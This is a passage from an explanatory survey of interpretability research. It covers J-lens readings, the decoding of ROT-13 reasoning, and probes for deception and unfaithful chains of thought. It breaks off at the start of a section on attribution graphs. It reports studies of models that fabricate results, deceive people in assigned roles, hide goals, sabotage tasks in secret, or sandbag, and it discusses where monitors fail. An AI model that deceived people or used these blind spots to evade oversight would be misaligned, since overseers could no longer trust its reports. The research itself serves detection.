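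If a J-lens vector is a general-purpose representation, one swap should also work for many different questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes how swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. In the full results, which covered 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. At normal strength, swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, and swaps between numbers never succeeded. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-lens. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the representation it uses for them doesn't match the vectors for the number words.

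These swaps show that the J-space can carry hidden steps, but a direction outside it might do so equally well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues derived a direction for each concept without the J-lens, by averaging activations on prompts that involved the concept. They then split this direction into its J-space component and the remainder, and swapped each part separately. The table gives the results for two tasks. In the first, the model silently chose an item, such as a sport, and then named it. A swap succeeded if the new item was among the model's top five answers. In the second, the model answered two-step questions, and a swap succeeded only if the new answer ranked first.

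| What the researchers swapped | Naming a chosen item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space contents held fixed | 0% | 6% |

For the two-step questions, the J-space component usually made up only 10–15% of the directions' variance but produced most of the effect. The last row suggests that even the remainder worked mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. This is the best evidence that J-lens readings show steps the model uses, not just information that accompanies those steps. The evidence is limited to short factual questions with one missing link, where about four in ten swaps failed.

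### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also tested what Sonnet 4.5 could do with much of its J-space removed. At every position in a band of layers, they removed the activation's components along the ten most active J-lens vectors. They kept the vectors for tokens that the intact model ranked among its ten most likely next tokens, because removing those could have blocked the answer itself rather than the reasoning behind it.

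With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while ordinary text prediction changed far less. Scores stayed close to normal for multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment and grammar, picking the odd one out and extracting answers from a passage. Scores for analogies, translation, summarising, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets fell well below those of the smaller, intact Haiku 4.5. Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't depend on the J-space, but the results were mixed. The model could still choose a fact from several options, but it did badly on TriviaQA, a quiz in which it has to supply the fact itself. *J-Space* adds that stronger ablations, or ablations in later layers, can damage coherence generally, so the two groups of tasks are not completely separate.

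On school maths problems, the ablation did much less harm when the model wrote out its working in a chain of thought than when it had to answer immediately. The researchers attribute this to the model no longer needing to hold intermediate results in the J-space once it has written them down.

Some hidden computation bypasses the J-space. To continue a passage with lines of fixed width, a model has to track how many characters it has used. When Sonnet 4.5 continued such a passage, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and replacing every count in the forties with one in the sixties did not move its line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for only the first letter of the number, the model answered "F" before the swap and "S" after it, without writing a number either time. The J-lens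 therefore misses information that a model is using for a routine task, but can show it once the model has to report it or reason with it.

### Changing hidden reasoning by training what a model would say

If a model's silent reasoning uses representations of things it could say, then training it to say something in one situation should affect its reasoning in that situation even when nobody asks it to speak. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

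The researchers took ten thousand tasks, had Haiku 4.5 begin each one, and cut the transcript off at a random turn. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" A copy of the model, given extracts from Anthropic's written principles for Claude, wrote a reflection of two to four paragraphs. The researchers removed the extracts and trained Haiku 4.5 to produce the reflection from the transcript and question alone. The training signal came only from the reflection, so the model was never trained directly to behave differently in the task itself.

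The tests that followed did not ask the model to reflect. One placed it in the middle of a transcript in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one, then asked for a progress summary. The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 for admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting it as real. Another test instructed the model to play a professional role with a hidden deceptive purpose, such as exaggerating legal risks to raise fees. The deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" also appeared more often in J-lens readings of the prompts, before the model had written anything.

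The researchers then deleted the J-lens vectors for words of this kind from both the original and the trained model:

| Test | Original model | Trained model | Original, words deleted | Trained, words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive role | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the planted-bug test, the deletion removed nearly all the improvement and had no effect on the original model, as the account predicts. The other test gives weaker support, because the deletion made both models more deceptive and narrowed the gap between them only from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of that improvement must depend on something else, which could be J-space content missing from the list of deleted words or changes that the J-lens does not detect.

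### Reading chains of thought written in code

The lenses can also help when a chain of thought is written in a form people can't read. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open reasoning model, to write its answers in ordinary English and its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. They tried to recover the reasoning from the model's activations without using the cipher, and could check their results by decoding the text.

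Fang and Marks asked 50 questions that required two intermediate facts, such as the capital of the state in which a certain president was born. The model answered 72% of them correctly. As the model spelled out each encoded word, the logit lens often showed the English word in the later middle layers, most reliably around layer 58. To reconstruct whole passages, they took the top logit-lens token at every position, dropped repeats and asked a small language model to turn the result into readable English. A larger model then graded how closely the reconstruction matched the true reasoning.

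At layer 40, the transcript was mostly noise. At layer 58, a transcript began "so figure out capital city state where US president 190 was born" after the researchers discarded low-scoring tokens. This filter improved the grades significantly, but averaging over several neighbouring layers barely helped.

The experiment was a favourable case for the logit lens. Fang and Marks made the training data by encoding the model's own English reasoning, and they fine-tuned the model lightly, leaving the unembedding matrix unchanged. The model could therefore learn to reason much as before and apply the cipher in its late layers. Fang and Marks acknowledge that a code that emerged during reinforcement learning might be more complicated than a letter-for-letter cipher and might leave less English in the activations. Researchers have also tried the logit lens on latent reasoning models, which are a harder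 case because there is no encoded text to check a reading against.

### Detecting unfaithful chains of thought

A readable chain of thought may still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the J-lens to look for signs of this in how activations change over the chain. Its method, VERITAS, compares pairs of faithful and unfaithful chains for the same question. It divides each chain into five stages and averages the activations at every layer within each stage. The difference between the faithful and unfaithful averages is a direction, and the J-lens gives the words closest to it. On one benchmark, these words included "text", "provided" and "assess".

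For a new chain, VERITAS measures how strongly the activations match these words at each layer and stage, which words match best, and how steadily the matches change from one layer or stage to the next. A simple classifier then combines the measurements into a verdict.

Wang and colleagues tested VERITAS on five datasets and measured its balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful chains. Guessing gives 50%. VERITAS averaged 74.9% with activations from Qwen3-4B and 73.7% with those from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 65.5% and 64.4% for the best competing methods. Its results ranged from 88% on BonaFide, which uses misleading hints, to about 62% on difficult biomedical questions. A classifier trained on one dataset kept 88–90% of its balanced accuracy on others, so it had learned more than patterns specific to that dataset.

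However, VERITAS records the activations of Qwen or Llama as they process finished chains, most of which were written by other models. The results therefore show that a model's activations while processing a chain contain clues to whether the chain is faithful, but not that the J-lens has exposed the hidden computation behind it. In BonaFide, a chain counts as faithful if it acknowledges the hint, so a careful reader could judge faithfulness from the text alone. VERITAS did beat language models that judged the written chains, but those models had only 7 and 8 billion parameters.

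### Limits and possible remedies

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it has no single entry for a concept that takes several tokens to write. When Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, the J-lens showed the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues propose a "template lens" for such words. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude writes passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. The researchers average the model's activations at the end of these passages and compare them with the averages for other words:

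$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

Here $\mu_w$ is the average activation before word $w$, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance over all the passages. The small term $\lambda I$ keeps the calculation stable. The vector $t_w$ represents what distinguishes activations just before $w$ from activations in general.

The template lens read "blackmail" as a whole word. When a model was asked the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the Tchaikovsky template for the Beethoven one changed its answer from "Russian" to "German". The template lens worked about equally well for concepts of one to four tokens, while the J-lens became much worse as concepts got longer. But the template lens needs a few hundred forward passes per word and a vocabulary chosen in advance, and like the tuned lens it sometimes skips intermediate steps and shows the final answer. A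 further extension, the "oracle lens", uses language models trained to propose whole phrases. It needs no fixed list but takes considerably more compute.

Even with longer phrases, a reading does not show how its concepts are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together whether or not the model had connected them. Gurnee and colleagues leave this problem to future work. They also cannot make sense of some readings, and don't know whether these contain noise or content they fail to recognise.

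The linear approximation causes different errors. A Jacobian describes the effect of small changes, but real activations can differ greatly, and the average Jacobian may not describe any individual prompt well. If later layers in the two-word example rotated activations by 90 degrees clockwise on half the prompts and anticlockwise on the other half, the average matrix would be zero and the J-lens would detect nothing. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) therefore describes J-lens directions in terms of how disturbances to an activation change the model's language output, which is only part of what the activation represents. Gurnee and colleagues reply that their qualitative results survive several changes to the calculation, such as holding attention patterns fixed or counting only effects on the current token. The swaps also test particular readings directly, since the model's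 actual layers produce the answer without relying on the approximation.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that most positions add little but noise to the J-lens's average Jacobian, and that using only the 10–20% of positions with the strongest Jacobians made the lens significantly better.

J-lens readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model. In Sonnet 4.5, meaningful concepts appear from about 38% of the way through until about 92%, after which the readings switch to the next word. The early layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or they may contain such content in a form the J-lens can't read. To get evidence that did not depend on the lens, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a blend of two country names as a single input. Before the 38% mark, the activations varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend, but from about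 that point on they switched sharply from one country to the other. This suggests that the boundary marks a real change in the model's processing, though the researchers still consider both explanations possible.

They also warn against treating the J-lens as a complete monitor. It has revealed when models recognised tests without saying so, and it has revealed the hidden aims of deliberately misaligned models. But if training made a misbehaviour as routine as deciding where to break a line, that misbehaviour might never enter the J-space.

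## Probes: simple detectors trained on activations

A lens turns an activation into a list of words, and a person has to notice which of them matter. A probe instead scores the activation for one property that researchers choose in advance, such as whether the model will answer "yes" or whether it believes what it has just written. The property doesn't have to correspond to a word. But researchers need labelled examples to train a probe, and mistakes in the labels carry over into its scores.

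### Building a probe

Researchers start with texts in two classes, for instance true and false statements. They run each text through the model and record the activation $h$ at a chosen layer and token, often the last one. They then look for a direction $w$ along which the two classes lie far apart. The score for a new activation is

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

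The product $w \cdot h$ measures how far the activation extends along the direction, $b$ sets the point at which the score crosses one half, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

There are two common ways to find $w$. Logistic regression adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights, called regularisation. The other method averages the activations in each class and subtracts one average from the other:

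$$w = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$$

Difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions. Suppose activations have only two numbers, and a true statement contributes (1, 0) and a false one (−1, 0). The topic contributes (3, 3) or (−3, −3), whether or not the statement is true. True statements then lie at (4, 3) and (−2, −3), and false ones at (2, 3) and (−4, −3). The difference of means is (2, 0), the direction in which truth moves an activation. It classifies badly because the false statement at (2, 3) scores higher than the true one at (−2, −3). Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), along which the topic cancels out and the classes separate perfectly. But adding (1, −1) to an activation would change more than truth, so it is worse for steering.

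*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes this weakness of logistic regression. In its experiments, difference-of-means probes were about as accurate as logistic regression, and their directions had more influence on what the models wrote. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) stresses that logistic regression can separate the classes better when their averages are a poor guide. But in *Decodability is Not Causality*, a logistic-regression probe for truth was at least 98% accurate on its training data at every regularisation strength tested, and the researchers could not say which features it relied on without arbitrarily choosing one strength.

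Good training data can remove some of the interference. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that if the examples come in pairs that differ only in the behaviour of interest, subtracting one group's average activation from the other's cancels whatever the pairs share.

Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

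### Answers settled before the reasoning starts

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used difference-of-means probes to test whether models settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. They gave five small models four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sport is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activation at the colon. They labelled each activation with the answer the model gave after its chain of thought. They also shuffled whether option A or B meant "yes", so a probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

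They built each probe from 500 questions and tested it on another 500. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer.

| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Social norms | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Sport | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |

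The probes were weakest on logical deduction, where written reasoning also helped the models most. A chain of thought raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on that task from 65.4% to 89.6%, but raised its accuracy on anachronisms only from 87.4% to 87.8%. The models apparently worked out the deductions while writing the chain of thought, but reached most of their other answers before writing it. When the researchers replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The early answers could still change, since a misleading chain of thought altered 52–78% of answers about anachronisms, the task on which the probes were nearly perfect.

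Cox and colleagues tested whether the probe direction influences the answer by steering with it at every token the model wrote. For comparison, they steered with random vectors of the same length at right angles to it. The probe direction changed more answers than the random vectors did for every model and task, and the difference was clearest in the two largest models. Steering strongly with random vectors tended to push the share of changed answers towards 50%, as guessing would.

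The researchers then looked at the reasoning that accompanied the changed answers. In one example, a model first answered a question about the footballer Lionel Messi correctly. After being steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and gave the wrong answer. In another, a model correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected that same statement. A second language model sorted a sample of 200 responses by type. It found 47 with false premises that supported the new answer, 40 with true premises that did not support it, and 108 with false premises that did not support it.

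More than half the sample was therefore incoherent, which general damage to the model would also produce. The 47 responses with a consistent but false argument are better evidence that steering changed the answer and the model then generated reasons for it. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that they also steered the final answer tokens, so some of the effect may have bypassed the reasoning.

The results were weaker on GPT-OSS 20B, an open model trained to reason at length. The probes' AUROC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering changed hardly more answers than random vectors did. The researchers suspect that such models settle more of their answers in the chain of thought. But *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Bigelow and colleagues) found that steering works best while a model is still uncertain, so steering could also have failed on anachronisms because the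 model had firmly committed to its answer early on.

### When the text lags behind the answer

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. It predicted the model's final answer from each partial chain of thought by using a probe, by interrupting the model and making it answer at once, and by having a different model read the text so far and report whether it pointed to an answer.

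Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance, probably because the answer is not present at every position in a long text. The researchers therefore used an attention probe, which combines activations from multiple tokens and learns how much weight to give each one.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, well before the text revealed a conclusion. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference between how fast the probe and the text monitor gained accuracy. The difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS therefore still had a substantial gap on the harder questions.

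In one case, the probe assigned over 90% confidence to DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer about the meaning of "New World Order" before the model had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The researchers call such text performative, but it may not be misleading, since a model that checks a tentative answer before announcing it would show the same delay. The model could also give the answers when forced to, which shows that the probe had not worked them out by itself.

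Some of the written reasoning was genuine. Reconsiderations, backtracking and sudden realisations were about twice as frequent per step in responses where the probe's confidence was not consistently high. But changes in the probe's reading did not reliably come before or after changes of mind in the text. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident kept 97% of the original accuracy on MMLU-Redux and used 68% fewer tokens, so much of the later text had contributed little to the answer.

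### Which written steps matter

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) applied probes to individual steps in mathematical reasoning. For each of five models, they kept only problems that the model solved with a chain of thought but usually failed without one. They counted a step as important if the model could not reach the right answer without it. To find these steps, they removed sentences one at a time and checked whether at least four of five new completions were still correct. They also required the shortened chain to be text that the model could plausibly have written.

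The order of removal matters because a step may be dispensable only while another is present. When the researchers ranked steps by their measured influence on later text, 18–31% of the steps remained. When Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked them from the text alone, 31–43% remained. Removing steps in random order left 22–33%, so the comparison is better evidence that Gemini ranked the steps poorly than that the internal measure ranked them well.

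The probes give better evidence. The researchers averaged the activations over each step's tokens, combined the averages from all layers, and trained a small neural network to predict from them whether the step was removable. This probe was right at least 80% of the time, without access to any later text. Gemini, working from the text, was right at most 60% of the time, but the comparison favoured the probe because Gemini had not learned from labelled steps. ModernBERT, a smaller language model that the researchers trained on the same labels, also did worse than the probe. Step length, position and other surface features together explained only part of the probe's accuracy.

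Probes on one model's activations also predicted which steps mattered in a different model's written chain, about as accurately as probes on the second model's own activations. A capable enough reader must therefore be able to recover the information from the chain itself. Nikankin and colleagues have shown that activations make this information easier to extract, but they haven't shown that the model that wrote the chain left it out of the text.

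### Probes for deception

A deception probe needs examples in which a model says something it believes to be false. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* why these are hard to obtain. A model trained to give a false answer may do so by reflex. A model told to play a liar may only be following instructions. Some prompts may also change what the model believes. A detector tested on such cases may fail on a model that deceives people strategically.

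In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to improve the labels. They trained 13 model organisms that reasoned openly about a hidden behaviour, such as inventing academic citations, but denied it in their answers. They also collected lies from 31 ordinary models instructed or pressured to lie. One detector was an established probe, trained on activations from a model instructed to be honest or dishonest. For another, they asked the model "did you lie?" after each response and read the activation at its yes-or-no reply.

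On lies induced by prompts, the detectors generally worked better on more capable models. On the model organisms, the established probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, barely above chance, and the follow-up probe's fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The established probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the problem was that its threshold, set on ordinary text, no longer suited the new models. A language model that read the chains of thought scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected lies that were visible in those chains. They also found an apparent calibration error in the established probe's released code. The original evaluation reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate, but the corrected figure was 73.2%.

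Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results with more varied training data. Their dataset contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, with equal numbers of honest and dishonest examples. In most transcripts, a user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the reply is true or false. The falsehoods contradict something in the transcript or a well-known fact, so the researchers could label them without knowing what a particular model believed.

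The researchers tested the probes on agents doing an ordinary task. In some runs, the agents were also told to carry out a hidden one. After each action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". On the SHADE-Arena tests, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The difference was larger at a strict threshold. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent and a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe flagged 25–28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. Performance was still improving when the researchers had used all their training data.

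The probes also transferred to lies that no reader could identify from the transcript. The researchers tested them on eight models that denied having a hidden goal, including seven model organisms from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two with a secret belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one trained to do badly at maths. But the researchers got similar results without a probe by comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to admitting and denying the lie. The median AUROC was 0.913 for that method and 0.908 for the probe, so much of the signal was available in the model's output probabilities.

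### Correlated cues

Training data can contain clues unrelated to the property a probe is meant to detect. *Rift* (2026) reports that a lie probe trained on facts from one subject perfectly separated honest from false answers in other subjects at some layers. However, the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the experiment's template for producing lies. *Position* (2026) found that existing deception probes often flagged harmless sarcasm and recitation as deceptive.

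von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes for such clues. They had models answer factual questions as an ordinary assistant and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Most of the probes separated the true and false answers well, but the prompt alone gave the label away. The researchers then placed both answers under the character's prompt, so that only the answers differed.

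In another test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the false one, "[11]", followed it. The table gives AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for three of the earlier probes and a new one. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| Training data | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Formatting test |
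|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict given facts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, some with instructions to answer wrongly (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The earlier probes had evidently learned to associate honesty with obeying instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues broke that association by including questions where obeying meant answering wrongly. The perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising, because they designed the training data with that kind of clue in mind. The score of 0.976 is more impressive, because the probe never saw the characters in training. Other clues probably remain. On another model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the formatting test and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 when both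 answers shared the character's prompt.

Part of the disagreement is about what should count as a lie. von Klinski and colleagues want a probe to flag a flat-earther character that contradicts what the default assistant believes, whereas Smith and colleagues doubt that such role-play is deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues met the same problem with a model they trained to promote a fictional cloud provider only to business customers. Their probe caught 94% of the model's false denials of this goal to business customers, but only 2% of the same denials to free users. They suggest that the model behaves as a different character with free users, and that this character may not believe it has the goal. A developer who tested only the free version would have missed the goal.

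Deception may also be too broad a target for a single probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) built probes for 16 kinds of deception and found that the probes' scores fell into several distinct groups.

Researchers also check that a probe has found something real by repeating the training with shuffled labels or using a model with random weights. In the study of reasoning steps, a probe on a model with random weights did worse than one on a trained model but still beat chance, so some of the accuracy came from simple properties of the input. Passing such a check does not show that the model uses the direction the probe found. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested probe directions for giving in to pressure on three models. Removing a direction with a probe score of 0.632 had no effect on behaviour, although the score was significantly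 better than with shuffled labels. Removing a direction with a score of 0.710 also had no effect, while removing one with a score of 0.778 lowered the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points.

### Rare events and false alarms

Even a probe without misleading clues can be hard to use when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that a developer runs one on a million responses, of which 100 are bad. The probe catches 95% of the bad responses and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. It catches 95 bad responses and flags 9,999 harmless ones. If $r$ is the share of responses that are bad, $t$ the hit rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

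$$\frac{rt}{rt + (1-r)f} = \frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

For half the alarms to be correct at the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate, but it usually lowers the hit rate too, and AUROC does not show by how much. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for false statements by AI agents. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979 and caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 18.9% at 1%. At the 1% rate, the developer in the example would catch 19 bad responses and have 9,999 false alarms.

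Long tasks make false alarms more likely when a monitor scores every step. If each step has a 1% false-alarm rate and errors are independent, a harmless 50-step run has about a 39% chance of at least one alarm. Hollinsworth and colleagues had to ask a more specific question to limit false alarms on one set of long tasks, and they expect false alarms to be a challenge in real deployments.

A developer could use a probe, which takes little compute, to select responses for a second check. If the second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the probe's, both would flag about 90 of the bad responses, with 100 false alarms. In practice, the same sarcasm or role-play may trigger both monitors, which would leave more false alarms than this.

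## Sparse features and attribution graphs: tracing the steps of a computation

A lens or probe shows what an activation contains at one point in the model, but not how the model got from one concept to the next, such as from "Dallas" to "Texas". To trace these steps, researchers need units they can interpret individually and a way to measure how those units affect each other.

### From neurons to features

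Most neurons, the individual elements of a model's MLPs, respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to use as units for tracing a computation. This is probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them, which is called superposition.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents Texas as (1, 0), rhyme as (0, 1) and sarcasm as (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron is active for both Texas and sarcasm, so its value alone is ambiguous. Even the full activation (0.7, 0.7) could mean sarcasm or a mixture of Texas and rhyme. If only a few concepts are usually present at once, sarcasm is the better guess.

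A sparse autoencoder (SAE) makes this kind of guess on a large scale. It encodes an activation $h$ as a long list of feature strengths $f$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features:

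$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i\rVert$$

In the two-neuron example, both readings reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the penalty is about $\lambda$ for sarcasm alone and $1.4\lambda$ for Texas plus rhyme. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Without the factor $\lVert d_i\rVert$, training could lower the penalty just by shrinking $f_i$ and lengthening $d_i$ to match.

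In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 65,536 features on one layer of a small DeepSeek-R1 model, where each token's activation contains 4,096 numbers. On average, 85 features were active per token, and they explained 84.2% of the variance in the activations.

### How features get their labels

Training produces numbered features without names. To label a feature, researchers look at the passages where it is most active and the output tokens it makes more likely. A language model can also write the label, and researchers can then test whether it predicts which new passages activate the feature. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.82–0.84 on such a test for passages that activated a feature most strongly, but only 0.69–0.73 for a random sample of activating passages,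 where guessing gives 0.5. The labels therefore describe strong activations better than weak ones. Labels can be wrong even in simple domains. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first thought that a feature responded to sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

Labels such as "reflection" are harder to justify. Galichin and colleagues looked for features that were active around words like "perhaps" and "alternatively", and selected 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. Strengthening one of them raised the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems out of 30. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the best result was an increase from 93.2% to 95.4%, but the researchers had used that benchmark to choose which features to test further.

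In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such features respond to reasoning or only to its typical vocabulary. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text. They inserted a few of each feature's most activating words into ordinary web text, which made 45–90% of the features significantly more active. For 248 of the remaining features, Gemini 3 Pro wrote non-reasoning text that activated the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. None of the 248 counted as a genuine reasoning feature.

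The second test was strict, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find a handful of counterexamples, and a mostly accurate feature could fail. Ma and colleagues also accept that a model may spread reasoning over many features. Their result is a good reason to distrust a feature labelled "reflection", but a weaker reason to distrust one labelled "Texas", since anyone can check whether a passage is about Texas.

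### Building an attribution graph

An SAE describes the activations at one layer, but it doesn't show how the MLPs turn earlier features into later ones. Each feature typically involves many neurons, and each neuron applies its own nonlinear function, so the connections become unmanageable. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda addressed this in 2024 with transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it can stand in for the MLP.

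Ameisen and colleagues use a version in which each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}h^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^\ell$ contains the feature strengths at layer $\ell$, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The loss again combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, the largest cross-layer transcoder had 30 million features. About 235 were active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

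Replacing all the MLPs with these features gives a "replacement model" that researchers can read. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore copy the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original model's run, and add an error term wherever the features don't fully reconstruct an MLP's output. The two models' outputs then match exactly on that prompt, although the models may still compute them differently.

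With the attention patterns and normalisation fixed, features affect each other linearly. The attribution from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

If the "Texas" feature has a strength of 2 and its weight to "say Austin" is 0.5, it contributes 1 to "say Austin". The sum of all contributions to "say Austin" is its total input before the threshold. The arrows in the attribution graph represent these contributions and connect input tokens, features, error terms and possible outputs.

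A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute sizes of the arrows and scale them so that the arrows into each node add up to 1. If $M$ is the matrix of these scaled values, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

Removing nodes with little influence on the output typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. The researchers then group related features by hand, for instance putting several features about Texas into one box.

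The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To check it, the researchers suppress or strengthen features in that model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. For pairs of features, the predicted influence of the earlier feature on the later one had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after an intervention but much worse many layers later.

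### Two-step recall

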